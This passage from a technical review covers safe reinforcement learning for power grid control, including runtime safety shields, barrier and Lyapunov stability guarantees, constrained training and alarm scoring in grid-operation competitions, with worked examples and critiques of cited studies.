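On six simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, the method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a physical robot arm, it achieved about 3 times as many. It has no formal guarantee. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had usually detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation.

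### Simulating one step ahead

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a checker for Grid2Op that simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the checker rejects the action and does nothing instead. These details come from the paper's appendix, whereas the main text describes a limit of 100% and a search for the safe action closest to the rejected one.

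Malik tested the checker on a simulated 14-substation grid with forced line outages. In the full design, a high-level policy chooses from a short list of preselected actions, and the checker examines its choice. The table gives averages over 20 episodes, each capped at 200 steps (just under 17 hours).

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learned policy | 50 | 121% | 0 |
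| Plain policy with the check | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| High-level policy with the check | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The check tripled the plain policy's survival. It intervened only once every four episodes with the high-level policy, so that controller's success probably comes more from its short list of actions than from the check. Malik gives no outage results for the high-level policy without the check, and those would have shown whether this is right.

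The comparison also lacks a controller that does nothing. According to the appendix, the short list contained only "no action" and disconnecting single lines, so a controller that almost always did nothing might have scored just as well. Without forced outages, the plain policy lasted 164 steps and the checked policy 188, yet the do-nothing agent in Zetto and colleagues' tests survived about 850 steps on average on a 14-substation grid. The check may have helped mainly by stopping the learned policy from doing harm.

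Malik then ran the controllers, without retraining, on the larger simulated grid from the 2021 competition. The full design and the plain policy with no check both survived all 200 steps, with almost the same peak loadings (87% and 88%). The test was too easy to show whether the check helps on a larger grid.

### Looking up a safe action

Bo and colleagues test whether the next state would lie in a control invariant set, a region where the system can stay indefinitely. Their Safety Supervisor works as follows:

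1. Predict the next state from the proposed action.
2. If that state is inside the set, carry out the action.
3. If it is outside, retrain the policy on this failure and let it propose again.
4. After a fixed number of failed attempts, take a safe action from a table prepared in advance.

On a simulated chemical reactor, one trained policy left the set in 7.91% of 10,000 episodes without the supervisor and in none with it. After the retraining, the policy failed in only 0.02% of episodes without supervision.

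Bo and colleagues then added random disturbances. A supervisor that checked only the expected next state let the reactor leave the set in 28 of 10,000 episodes. They then had the software search for the worst disturbance in the assumed range and accept an action only if the reactor would stay in the set under that disturbance. This version had no failures. Each search took about 0.2 seconds and each round of retraining about 2 seconds, so two rounds fit into the reactor's six-second control interval.

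The proof assumes unlimited retraining at a single step, so that the policy eventually tries a safe action. When there is time for only two rounds of retraining, the guarantee depends on the table. A table is practical for the reactor because its state has only two variables, concentration and temperature. A table for a transmission grid would need entries for an enormous number of combinations of demand, generation and topology.

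### Checking that recovery is still possible

Goodall's recovery-based shield instead accepts the learned controller's action if the fallback could still bring the system safely back into its invariant set afterwards.

The shield predicts the recovery with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of likely values with each prediction. The shield computes a region of likely states for each step of the recovery. All the regions must lie within the limits, and the last must also lie inside the invariant set.

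Goodall's first theorem gives a guarantee for the whole run. Let ε_t be the chance of a failed recovery that the designer accepts at step t. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Once the system is inside the invariant set X_inv, the fallback keeps it there under every disturbance in the assumed range.
- The system starts inside X_inv, and all of X_inv lies within the limits.
- The accepted chances ε_0, …, ε_T add up to ε.

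Then

$$P\big(x_t \in X_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t = 0,\dots,T\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The proof goes step by step, starting from a state in which the fallback can keep the system safe. If the check passes at a later step, a new way back exists with probability at least 1 − ε_t. If the check fails, the fallback follows the way back from an earlier check. The chance that at least one passed check is wrong is no more than the sum of the separate chances, even if the errors are related.

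Because the contributions from each step add up, each one must be very small over long periods. With a total allowance of 1%, each step could contribute about five in a million over a seven-day episode, about 1.2 in a million over a 28-day episode of 8,064 steps (0.01/8,064), and about one in ten million over a year. Goodall's experiments mostly used one in 100,000, which would add up to 8% over the 28 days and more than 100% over a year, when the theorem would guarantee nothing.

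Such small probabilities are hard to confirm by simulation. By a formula that Goodall quotes, 99% confidence in 1.2 in a million would take about 3.7 million simulated recoveries at every step, without a single failure. The Gaussian process avoids this by calculating the regions directly, but it needs further assumptions. A second theorem, the central one in the paper, requires the system and the fallback to respond smoothly to small changes, the model's stated uncertainty to be accurate, and the predictions to follow a bell curve closely. At 1.2 in a million, the relevant part of the curve is about 4.7 standard deviations from the mean, where there is almost no data to check its shape. A power grid also breaks the smoothness assumption whenever its protection system disconnects a line.

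In ten simulated control tasks, the shielded controllers committed some violations early in training, before the model had enough data to be accurate, but none by the end.

### Comparing track records

Veith, Logemann and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation Game*, compare the learned controller with the one it might replace. Both propose settings for reactive power, which raises or lowers the voltage. The existing controller follows a simple rule: it reduces reactive power when the voltage is too high and increases it when the voltage is too low. A module called the discriminator predicts how well each proposal would work and keeps a running average for each controller:

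$$y_{\text{new}} = y + \frac{u-y}{n},$$

where y is the old average, u the latest predicted score and n the averaging period. The learned controller takes over only after its proposals have scored better for some time. If its performance drops, the existing controller takes over again.

The test used a simulated medium-voltage grid, the kind that distributes power locally, and ran for 5,760 steps. A learned controller alone broke the grid's operating rules during training, while the combined controller never did. Veith and colleagues describe this as work in progress, and their simulation included no other actors that could disturb the voltage.

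The running average prevents rapid switching between the controllers, but it could also let a single dangerous action through. Suppose the learned controller averages 0.95, the existing one 0.90, and n is 100. If the learned controller then proposes an action with a predicted score of 0.20, its average falls only to 0.9425, so it stays in control and the action goes ahead. A separate veto on individual actions would prevent this.

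### When doing nothing makes things worse

A veto protects the grid only if the fallback is safer than the rejected action. Suppose a fault leaves a line loaded to 120% of its capacity, and the learned controller proposes a switching action that would lower this to 99%. A checker with a limit of 98% vetoes the action and does nothing. The line stays at 120%, and the protection system disconnects it ten minutes later. Malik's outage tests probably include cases like this, since peak loading with the plain policy averaged 114% despite more than 23 vetoes per episode.

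One remedy is to simulate the fallback as well and accept the learned action if it leads to a lower ρ_max than the fallback does. This takes one extra power flow calculation and would have allowed the switch to 99%. Another remedy is a stronger fallback, such as redispatching or, in the worst case, load shedding. The fallback also has to suit the danger. Load shedding, for example, did not stop the Iberian blackout.

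### Harm that comes later

An action can pass a one-step check and still cause a blackout an hour later. Malik acknowledges this and suggests simulating several steps. In the earlier maintenance example, an order to start the reserve power station when the line carried 85 MW came just in time. Demand rose by 5 MW at each five-minute step, so the line reached its 100 MW limit after three steps, and the station's 30 MW arrived with the fourth rise. A one-step check would have allowed the controller to wait at 85 MW, because the line would be at only 90% of its limit one step later. By then it would have been too late to start the station, and only load shedding could have prevented an overload.

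A learned safety critic estimates risk further into the future, but discounting can make it understate distant dangers. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a violation that is certain to happen in 20 steps counts as a risk of only 12%.

Checking one step ahead is enough if the checker also tests whether the fallback could recover from the state at the end of that step. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, hand control to the fallback if the proposed action could

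- lead to an unsafe state during the next control period, or
- lead to a state at the end of it from which the fallback can't keep the system safe.

A system that starts in a recoverable state then always stays in one. In the maintenance example, waiting at 85 MW would fail the second test, and a suitable fallback would start the power station in time.

Damare and colleagues tested this on simulated microgrids, which are small local grids that can run on their own. The learned controller regulated the voltage of a solar installation, and the fallback was a droop controller, a standard device that adjusts voltage in proportion to changes in power. The system stayed safe even when they attacked the learned controller's neural network. But their microgrids had at most three energy sources, and finding the recoverable states of a large transmission grid is much harder.

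### Wrong models and limited fallbacks

All these guarantees depend on the model used for the predictions. Bo and colleagues' 28 failures came from ignoring disturbances, and Goodall's early violations came from a model with too little data. Allowing for the worst disturbance helps only if the designer has included that disturbance in the model. Before the Iberian blackout, a checker that assumed every power plant would stay connected could have approved actions that the real grid would not have survived.

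Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about the fallback controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that thoroughly verifies the fallback and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) take the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replacing advance verification of the fallback with checks during operation. They proved their design safe and used it to prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks controlling the aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands. The checks still need an accurate model and enough computing time.

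A fallback that works in only a small region takes over too often. On a simulated hopping robot, Goodall's shield intervened at every step. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright but apparently nothing for moving forward. In a task with a pole on a moving cart, the shielded controller earned an average reward of 31, while a method without a shield earned 152 and stayed safe with a probability of 98%.

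*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses several fallback controllers, each of which can recover from different states. The method computes the safe regions in advance and selects the relevant ones during operation. Selecting them took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most. The system kept a wheeled robot safe in simulation and on real hardware. A grid designer could combine redispatching, returning to the reference topology and load shedding in the same way, but would first have to work out which states each can recover from.

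### When the controllers work against each other

The learned controller and the fallback can also get stuck in a loop. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes this happening with a simulated robot whose target lay behind an obstacle. At the edge of the danger zone, the learned controller kept driving the robot towards the target and the fallback kept driving it back. On a grid, the learned controller could propose the same vetoed action at every step while an overloaded line heats up. The software can avoid this by testing the next-ranked action after a veto.

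To avoid switching rapidly between controllers, Damare and colleagues return control to the learned controller only when the system will probably stay safe for several steps. A similar rule for line loading could compare a line's spare capacity with how fast its loading is rising. If loading is rising by 2 percentage points per step and the designer wants five safe steps, the line must be at least 10 points below its limit before the learned controller takes over again.

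Training can also reduce the conflict. When the recovery policy acts in place of the task policy, Thananjeyan and colleagues record the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it, so the task policy learns what happens when it proposes that action. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed its task. Wang and colleagues add a reward for choosing actions close to the fallback's in risky states. This greatly reduced violations in their simulations, but the learned controller may also copy the fallback's mistakes.

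## Building stability into the learned controller

A controller can simulate an action before carrying it out when it is managing line overloads, because it has minutes to decide. Frequency and voltage control often allow much less time. Researchers simulate learned frequency controllers in steps of 0.01 to 0.05 seconds, and many of these controllers receive only local measurements. Designers therefore try to build the controller so that its actions are acceptable without being simulated first.

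Constrained training limits constraint violations only on average, whereas barrier functions can keep the system within its limits at every step. Lyapunov functions can show that the system settles after a disturbance. The barrier and Lyapunov guarantees both depend on assumptions about the grid.

### Limits on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a cost C_t at each step as well as a reward r_t. The cost might be the share of lines that are overloaded. The agent has to solve

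$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d,$$

where d is the total cost the designer accepts. The usual method combines the two in a Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] - d\Big).$$

The multiplier λ is the penalty, in units of reward, for each unit of cost. An action that adds 3 units of reward and 1 unit of cost is worth taking at λ = 2 but not at λ = 4. Training alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ, which increases when the average cost is above the limit d and decreases when it is below.

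A limit on the average rate of overloads still allows an overload at any given step. If a designer allows overloads in 0.1% of steps, a line can be overloaded for two of the 2,016 steps in a simulated week. If those two steps are consecutive, Grid2Op normally disconnects the line. The agent would also stay within the limit if it ran for 99 weeks without an overload and then had 200 overloaded steps in the hundredth.

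Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, used a Lagrangian method to train an agent that disconnects customers after a short circuit. Once the fault has cleared, the voltage must return to 80% of nominal within 0.33 seconds, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds. The agent could disconnect up to 20% of the load at each of three locations per step. During training, the algorithm doubled the Lagrange multiplier λ after any violation and halved it otherwise.

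They tested the agent on a simulated grid with 39 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and customers connect. After a fault at bus 4, a standard agent left three buses below 90% at the half-second mark. The constrained agent met every deadline at the four monitored buses and also beat the standard agent on a fault that neither had seen in training. With one test fault of each kind, the experiment can't show how often the method fails.

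### A language model that adds to the training data

*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies constrained training to grid switching. Its agent uses soft actor-critic (SAC), with a second network that predicts future overloads and voltage violations.

Every 200 training steps, the software selects stored decisions that earned a low reward. It describes the grid, the action and any violations in text, and the open language model Qwen-2.5-7B proposes a different switching action. Grid2Op simulates the proposal, and the software adds the result to the training data alongside the original decision. A bad proposal therefore can't give the agent false information about the physics. The language model is used only during training, so it doesn't slow the controller down, but it raised training time from about 5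 hours to 35.

The table shows the results on two simulated grids. The violation columns give the percentage of steps with at least one overloaded line or at least one voltage outside its limits. ACE is an earlier method in which a language model suggests actions without considering safety.

| Method | Grid (substations) | Steps survived | Overloads | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 36 | 518 | 2.49% | 7.07% |
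| SAC with physics-based rules | 36 | 514 | 0.45% | 3.99% |
| ACE | 36 | 619 | 1.38% | 2.46% |
| ACE with safety cost | 36 | 684 | 1.50% | 3.67% |
| Full method | 36 | 1,028 | 0.82% | 1.44% |
| SAC | 118 | 92 | 1.03% | 4.34% |
| SAC with physics-based rules | 118 | 69 | 0.94% | 4.98% |
| ACE | 118 | 190 | 0.85% | 6.79% |
| ACE with safety cost | 118 | 271 | 0.49% | 3.11% |
| Full method | 118 | 357 | 0.42% | 1.73% |

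The full method kept both grids running longest. Adding the safety cost to ACE roughly halved violations on the larger grid but slightly increased them on the smaller one. A low violation rate also doesn't mean the grid keeps running. On the smaller grid, the physics-based rules led to the fewest overloads, but the grid lasted only half as long as under the full method.

The constraint itself may have had little effect. According to the paper, training penalises the agent only when the predicted cost exceeds 1, but the network that predicts the cost can only output values between 0 and 1. If the code matches this description, the penalty is always zero and the multiplier never changes. The safety cost could then help only indirectly, through a component that the reward and cost networks share and train together.

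The survival figures are also hard to interpret. The paper says the tests on the smaller grid were 864 steps long, but reports a survival of 1,028 steps. On the larger grid, the reported 357 steps is 18% of a week, while a controller that did nothing survived 19% in Dorfer and colleagues' tests on the grid from the same competition. The test weeks may differ in difficulty, and Zhang and colleagues' comparison for this grid doesn't include a do-nothing controller to show whether 357 steps is an improvement.

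### Barrier functions

A barrier function h(x) is positive when the system is within its limits, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. The controller may only take actions for which

$$h(x_{\text{next}}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

The safety margin can therefore shrink by at most a fraction α per step. After n steps it is at least (1 − α)^n times the original margin, so it never becomes negative.

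Suppose the frequency may deviate by up to 0.10 Hz from nominal and is now 0.06 Hz too low. The remaining margin, h(x), is 0.04 Hz. If α = 0.25, the margin after the next step must be at least 0.03 Hz, so the frequency may be at most 0.07 Hz too low. Without a response, rising demand would lower the frequency by another 0.03 Hz, and every 10 MW from a battery raises it by 0.01 Hz. The learned controller proposes 10 MW, which would leave the frequency 0.08 Hz too low. A filter increases the order to 20 MW, just enough to meet the condition. If demand might lower the frequency by 0.01 Hz more than forecast, the filter must increase the order to 30 MW.

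A battery limited to 10 MW could not satisfy the condition. The formula provides a guarantee only if the states within the limits form a control invariant set. Finding such a set is as hard here as it was for the runtime shields.

### A barrier in the reward

Some designers put a barrier in the reward instead, which encourages safe behaviour but doesn't enforce it. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, did this for the same load-shedding problem. From 1.5 seconds after the fault has cleared, the reward includes a penalty proportional to

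$$\sum_i \frac{1}{(V_i-0.95)^2},$$

where V_i is the voltage at bus i as a fraction of its nominal value. Earlier on, the formula uses lower limits. The penalty grows without bound as a voltage approaches the limit, so an agent that maximises its reward should keep away from it.

But the penalty falls again once the voltage is below the limit of 0.95. It is 10,000 at a voltage of 0.96, infinite at 0.95, 400 at 0.90 and only 44 at 0.80. A voltage of 0.90 gets the same penalty as a voltage of 1.00. The simulation also moves in steps, so a voltage can jump past the limit without incurring the infinite penalty. After a fault, the voltage starts below the limit and has to cross it anyway. These problems undermine the paper's argument that the voltages will almost surely respect the limits. A separate term in the reward does penalise low voltages, but the standard agent has that term too.

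The barrier agent still did better than the standard agent in the experiment. Vu and colleagues trained both agents on nine scenarios, with faults at three buses lasting 0, 0.15 or 0.28 seconds. After a 0.15-second fault at bus 4, all four monitored voltages recovered on time with the barrier agent, while the standard agent missed several deadlines. The barrier agent also did better after a fault at bus 7, which was not in the training set.

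One possible explanation is that the penalty encourages a wide margin above the limit, since it is four times as large at a voltage of 1.00 as at 1.05. An agent can get that margin by disconnecting more customers. Vu and colleagues compare the agents' voltages but not the amount of load they disconnected, so we don't know how much more load, if any, the safer agent shed.

### A filter that can't be overruled

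Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, enforce the limits on a frequency controller. They first compute a robust control invariant set S within the limits, along with a simple linear controller that keeps the system inside it. In state x, the safe actions are

$$\Omega(x) = \{u \in U : x_{\text{next}} \in S \text{ for every } d \in D\},$$

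where U contains the actions the equipment can perform and D the assumed disturbances. This is a barrier condition with α = 1, in which h measures the distance to the edge of S and the disturbance is always the worst one possible.

Many filters find the safe action closest to the learned controller's proposal, which means solving an optimisation problem at every step. Tabas and Zhang use a formula instead. Suppose the safe range for a single battery is 10 to 50 MW and the linear controller would choose 20. The neural network outputs a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means the linear controller's choice and −1 and 1 mean the ends of the safe range. An output of 0.5 means halfway from 20 to 50, or 35 MW, and −0.5 means 15 MW. Every output therefore corresponds to a safe action, and the network learns with the filter in place.

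The experiment used a simulated grid with nine buses, three generators, three controllable power sources and time steps of 0.05 seconds. The generators' rotor angles, which measure how far each machine has moved out of step, were allowed to deviate by at most 0.1 radians. The filtered controller stayed within this limit throughout training and cost less to run than the linear controller.

A comparison controller had no filter and instead received a penalty for each violation. It broke the limit early in training, learned to stay within it, and then broke it again in a test. The filtered controller stayed within the limit in that test under the same starting conditions and disturbances. The comparison controller had trained on only a limited number of disturbances, so avoiding violations in training was weak evidence of how it would handle new ones.

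The filter's guarantee covers only the disturbances in D. The designer can treat errors in the linear model as extra disturbances, but this enlarges D and so shrinks S.

### Energy that can only fall

A grid can stay within its limits and still swing back and forth indefinitely. To show that it will settle, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V(x), which is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else and always decreasing until the system reaches equilibrium. For a ball rolling in a bowl, V is the ball's total energy, which friction reduces until the ball rests at the bottom, wherever it started. Such a proof covers every starting point in a region, while simulations test only the starting points they are run from.

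Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, used this method for batteries and solar plants that respond to the frequency at their own bus. The frequency at bus i follows the swing equation:

$$M_i\dot\omega_i = p_i - D_i\omega_i - u_i(\omega_i) - \sum_j B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j).$$

Here ω_i is the deviation from nominal frequency, M_i is the inertia of the generators, p_i is the surplus power at the bus and D_i is the natural damping. The learned controller removes power u_i. The last term is the power flowing to neighbouring buses, which depends on the differences between the angles θ.

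Their Lyapunov function adds the energy of the spinning generators to the energy stored in the angle differences, plus a small correction term. Leaving the correction aside, it changes at the rate

$$\dot V = -\sum_i D_i(\omega_i-\omega^*)^2 - \sum_i(\omega_i-\omega^*)\big(u_i(\omega_i)-u_i(\omega^*)\big),$$

where ω* is the deviation at which the grid settles. The first sum always removes energy. The second does too if every u_i is monotone, meaning that it never decreases as the frequency rises, because the two brackets then have the same sign.

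Suppose the grid settles at 0.1 Hz above nominal, where a controller removes 5 MW. If the same controller removed only 3 MW at 0.2 Hz, the second sum would add energy to the swing instead of removing it. The natural damping might make up for this, but the proof would no longer hold.

Cui and colleagues build the monotonicity condition into the neural network. Each controller's response is made of connected straight segments. Training can change a segment's slope but can't make it negative, so the controller is monotone throughout training. It therefore searches for the lowest-cost response only among those that keep the grid stable.

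They tested the controllers on a simulated 39-bus grid, using a more detailed generator model than the one in the proof. An unrestricted neural network's average loss also converged during training, but when they ran it, the frequency swung violently. They had trained on runs of only two seconds, and a finite set of short runs can easily miss an instability. The monotone controllers remained stable, and their average loss was about 11% lower than that of the best linear controllers.

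These controllers stop the frequency from drifting but don't return it to its nominal value. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) extends the method to controllers that respond to the accumulated deviation, which allows the frequency to return to that value. Monotone networks again guarantee stability.

### Voltage controllers that don't overshoot

A similar condition applies to voltage. Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, and then Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, worked on distribution grids, which carry power from the transmission grid to customers. Solar inverters and batteries there can adjust their reactive power within moments. The voltages follow approximately

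$$v = Xq + v^{\text{env}},$$

where q is the reactive power at each bus, v^env is the part of the voltage that the controllers can't influence, and X describes how strongly reactive power affects voltage. Each controller reads its own voltage and lowers its reactive power if the voltage is too high.

The earlier work treated time as continuous, where a monotone response is enough. Real inverters act at intervals, so Feng and colleagues also had to limit the strength of the response. With a single bus and a linear controller of gain k, a voltage deviation e changes by

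$$e_{\text{next}} = (1-xk)\,e,$$

where x is the single entry of X. If xk = 0.5, a deviation of 4% shrinks to 2% and then 1%. If xk = 2.5, it becomes −6% and then 9%. The controller always pushes in the right direction but overshoots more each time. The deviation dies out only if xk is between 0 and 2. More frequent measurements allow a steeper response, because each correction then acts for a shorter time.

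In simulations on standard test grids, Feng and colleagues' controllers lowered the cost of recovering from a voltage disturbance by more than 26.7% compared with a linear controller, and restored the voltage 23.6% faster on average. Standard reinforcement learning often failed to stabilise the voltage. A trained controller chose an action in less than a millisecond.

A designer can set one slope limit for the whole grid or a separate limit for each bus. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) reports that separate, optimised limits reduced average cost by about 5% compared with a single limit and by about 18% compared with the best linear controller. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) loosens the condition further for controllers that can exchange data. Their responses only have to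 be monotone collectively, which widens the range of controllers that training can produce.

### Learning while the grid is running

Most of these controllers stop learning before they go into use, although demand and solar output keep changing. *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (Dong and Cui, 2026) instead keeps a simple linear controller at each bus and adjusts its gain during operation.

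Normally a bus would need data from the whole grid to know how its gain affects the other voltages. Dong and Cui prove that its own voltage record is enough, as long as the grid follows the linear model and demand and generation stay constant while the bus collects its data. In the shortest version of their rule, the new gain is

$$k_{\text{new}} = k + a\,(2e_0e_1 - \lambda k),$$

where e_0 and e_1 are two successive voltage deviations, a is the step size and λ discourages large gains. If both deviations have the same sign, the correction was too weak, and their product raises the gain. If the signs differ, the controller overshot and the gain falls. The full rule uses a longer record in the same way.

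A 30-day simulation of a 33-bus distribution grid used demand and solar data from a real grid. Voltages were outside the ±5% band for an average of 20.77 minutes a day with fixed gains and 0.90 minutes with learned gains. The simulation used the full nonlinear equations rather than the linear model behind the proof, which makes the result more convincing. However, the fixed gains suited the initial conditions, and the comparison doesn't show how well a different set of fixed gains would have done over the 30 days.

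The 0.90 minutes don't contradict the stability proof, which limits how large the deviations can become but doesn't promise that they stay within ±5%. On a single bus, the long-run limit is

$$|e| \le \frac{r}{1-\rho},$$

where r is the largest disturbance per step and ρ is the share of a deviation that can remain after each correction. If r is 0.5% and ρ is 0.5, the voltage stays within 1% of its target. If ρ is 0.95, the proof allows deviations of 10%, twice the permitted amount. The bound is usually looser still on a grid with many buses.

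### When an assumption fails

Each proof holds only for the grid that its equations describe.

| Proof | Main assumptions | What can happen if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tabas and Zhang: frequency stays within limits | Linear model, bounded disturbances, fixed topology | The system leaves the region S and may have no safe action left |
| Cui and colleagues: frequency settles | No line losses, constant voltages, angles of connected buses less than 90° apart, no delay | Generators fall out of step, or the controllers amplify the swings |
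| Feng and colleagues: voltage settles | Linear model of a branching grid without loops, response below a limit that depends on X and the measurement interval | Each correction overshoots more than the last |
| Dong and Cui: voltage deviations stay bounded | Same kind of linear model, bounded disturbances, gains below a limit that depends on X | Larger disturbances cause larger deviations, and excessive gains make them grow |

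Delay is a particular danger because the controller can look perfectly stable without it. With xk = 1.5, a voltage deviation of 4% goes to −2%, 1% and −0.5%. Now suppose that every measurement arrives one step late, so that

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - xk\,e_{t-1}.$$

Starting from two readings of 4%, the deviation goes to −2%, −8%, −5%, 7% and 14.5%. One step of delay lowers the limit on xk from 2 to 1. A designer who expects delays has to include them in the calculation or choose a gain well below the limit.

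The proofs also differ in how much the designer must know about the grid. Cui and colleagues' frequency proof works for any connected topology and doesn't require the lines' exact properties, as long as no switching action pushes the angles outside the permitted range. The voltage proofs require more knowledge. Dong and Cui's update rule needs no grid model, but the designer must still know enough about X to set a safe maximum gain.

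Switching can change X. Suppose a bus has x = 0.4 and a gain of 4, so xk = 1.6 and deviations die out. An operator then supplies the bus over a path with twice the reactance, the property of a line that determines how strongly reactive power affects the voltage. Now x = 0.8 and xk = 3.2, so a deviation of 1% becomes −2.2% and then 4.84%. The switching may have been a good remedy for an overload, and it would have passed a check of line loadings. *Online learning for robust voltage control under uncertain grid topology* (2023) addresses the case in which the controller lacks reliable information about the topology.

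Monotone networks can't provide the same guarantee for the switching controller itself. They work for a quantity such as battery power, which can rise smoothly with the frequency, but switching actions, such as splitting substation 48 or substation 55, have no natural order.

A designer can still make the two kinds of controller compatible by calculating the gain limit for every topology that the switching controller may choose, then keeping the gain below the lowest one. In the example, the limits are 2/0.4 = 5 and 2/0.8 = 2.5, so the gain has to stay below 2.5. This slows the response wherever x is small. In a topology with x = 0.05, each correction would remove less than 13% of the deviation. Alternatively, the designer can keep the higher gain and forbid the switching actions that would cause instability.

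## Calling a human operator

A controller's activation threshold depends on the state of the grid, but when it should call a person for help also depends on what the controller can do about that state. At 17:05 in the little grid, the short line was at 97% and the controller had to act, but it solved the problem by splitting the substation, without anyone's help. An hour later, the lines were below the threshold and the controller had nothing to do, but losing the short line would have cut off the first power station before any switching could help. An operator who saw a thunderstorm approaching would have wanted to know about this risk.

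### Alarms that use up attention

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, made the call for help part of the 2021 competition. At any step, the agent could raise an alarm for one of three areas of the simulated grid. Each alarm used up some of an "attention budget" α, which stood for the operator's limited attention:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases}\alpha_t - 1 & \text{if the agent raises an alarm,}\\ \min(3,\ \alpha_t+\mu) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

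where μ is 1.5/288 per five-minute step, or 1.5 per day. The agent could raise an alarm only if the budget covered the cost. With a full budget it could send three in a row, but then it had to wait 16 hours for each further alarm.

No human operators took part, and an alarm had no effect on the simulated grid. The organisers only scored whether it would have been useful. They assumed that an operator would ideally have 35 minutes to study the problem, and they ignored alarms sent more than an hour or less than about ten minutes before a blackout. If the agent raised a valid alarm T minutes ahead, its score for the episode was

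$$S = 100\,F\left[1-\left(\frac{|T-35|}{25}\right)^2\right],$$

where F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and about 0.67 if it did not. The formula printed in the paper has no square, but the published scores fit only the squared version. An episode without a blackout scored 100, and a blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. This alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

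Suppose the grid blacks out at 18:00. An alarm raised at 17:25 scores 100 if it names the right area. An alarm raised at 17:40 scores 64 if it names the right area and about 43 if it names the wrong one.

Suppose the agent has a budget of 1.2 at noon and raises an alarm about an overload, which it then relieves by itself. The budget falls to 0.2 and has recovered only to 0.54 by 17:25, so the agent can't warn anyone about the evening blackout. It scores −200 instead of a possible 100. The noon alarm lowered the score only by leaving too little budget for the evening alarm.

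### What the 2021 agents managed

The table compares the two best agents over 24 simulated weeks.

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks survived | 16 | 16 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with a budget below 1 | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

At that rate, the winner raised about 80 alarms during the test, and these gave valid warnings of five blackouts. Some of the others may have been reasonable at the time, since an agent can be in real trouble and still recover. But an operator would have had to investigate all of them.

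The agents were also poor at locating the problem. The individual scores imply that only one of the nine valid warnings identified the right area, while random guessing would have got about three right.

In six of the seven blackouts without a valid alarm, the runner-up's best alarm came ten minutes before the blackout, too late to count. This often happened just after the opponent had disconnected a high-voltage line. In the seventh, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and ran out of budget. It then made a long series of switching actions that took the grid far from its reference topology.

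The winner searched for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload and raised an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up based its alarms more directly on overloads and disconnected lines, but it also used a learned model to judge whether an alarm was appropriate.

Marot and colleagues attached the same alarm rule to two agents to test how much the choice of agent matters. The rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 simulated months for an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 for an agent that simulated remedies and applied them. The more capable agent solved many of these overloads itself, so alarms about them wasted the alarm budget. Simulating the loss of each line the opponent could attack raised the figures to 21 and 13.

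### Marking the losses the agent can't survive

The 2023 competition moved the warning to before the fault. The agent marks individual lines whose loss it does not expect to survive. If the opponent then disconnects a marked or unmarked line, the reward depends on what happens in the next 12 steps (one hour), according to the code in Grid2Op:

| Outcome | Line marked | Line not marked |
|---|---|---|
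| Grid survives the hour | −1 | +1 |
| Blackout within the hour | +2 | −10 |

When several lines fail at once, the code averages their scores. An agent that marked two of three failed lines before a blackout would get (2 + 2 − 10)/3 = −2. Completing the episode earns another point.

The agent loses 2 points for marking a line if the grid survives the loss of that line, and gains 12 if the loss causes a blackout. If the probability of a blackout is p, the agent should mark the line when 12p > 2(1 − p), or p > 1/7. It should therefore warn the operator even when the grid has an 85% chance of surviving.

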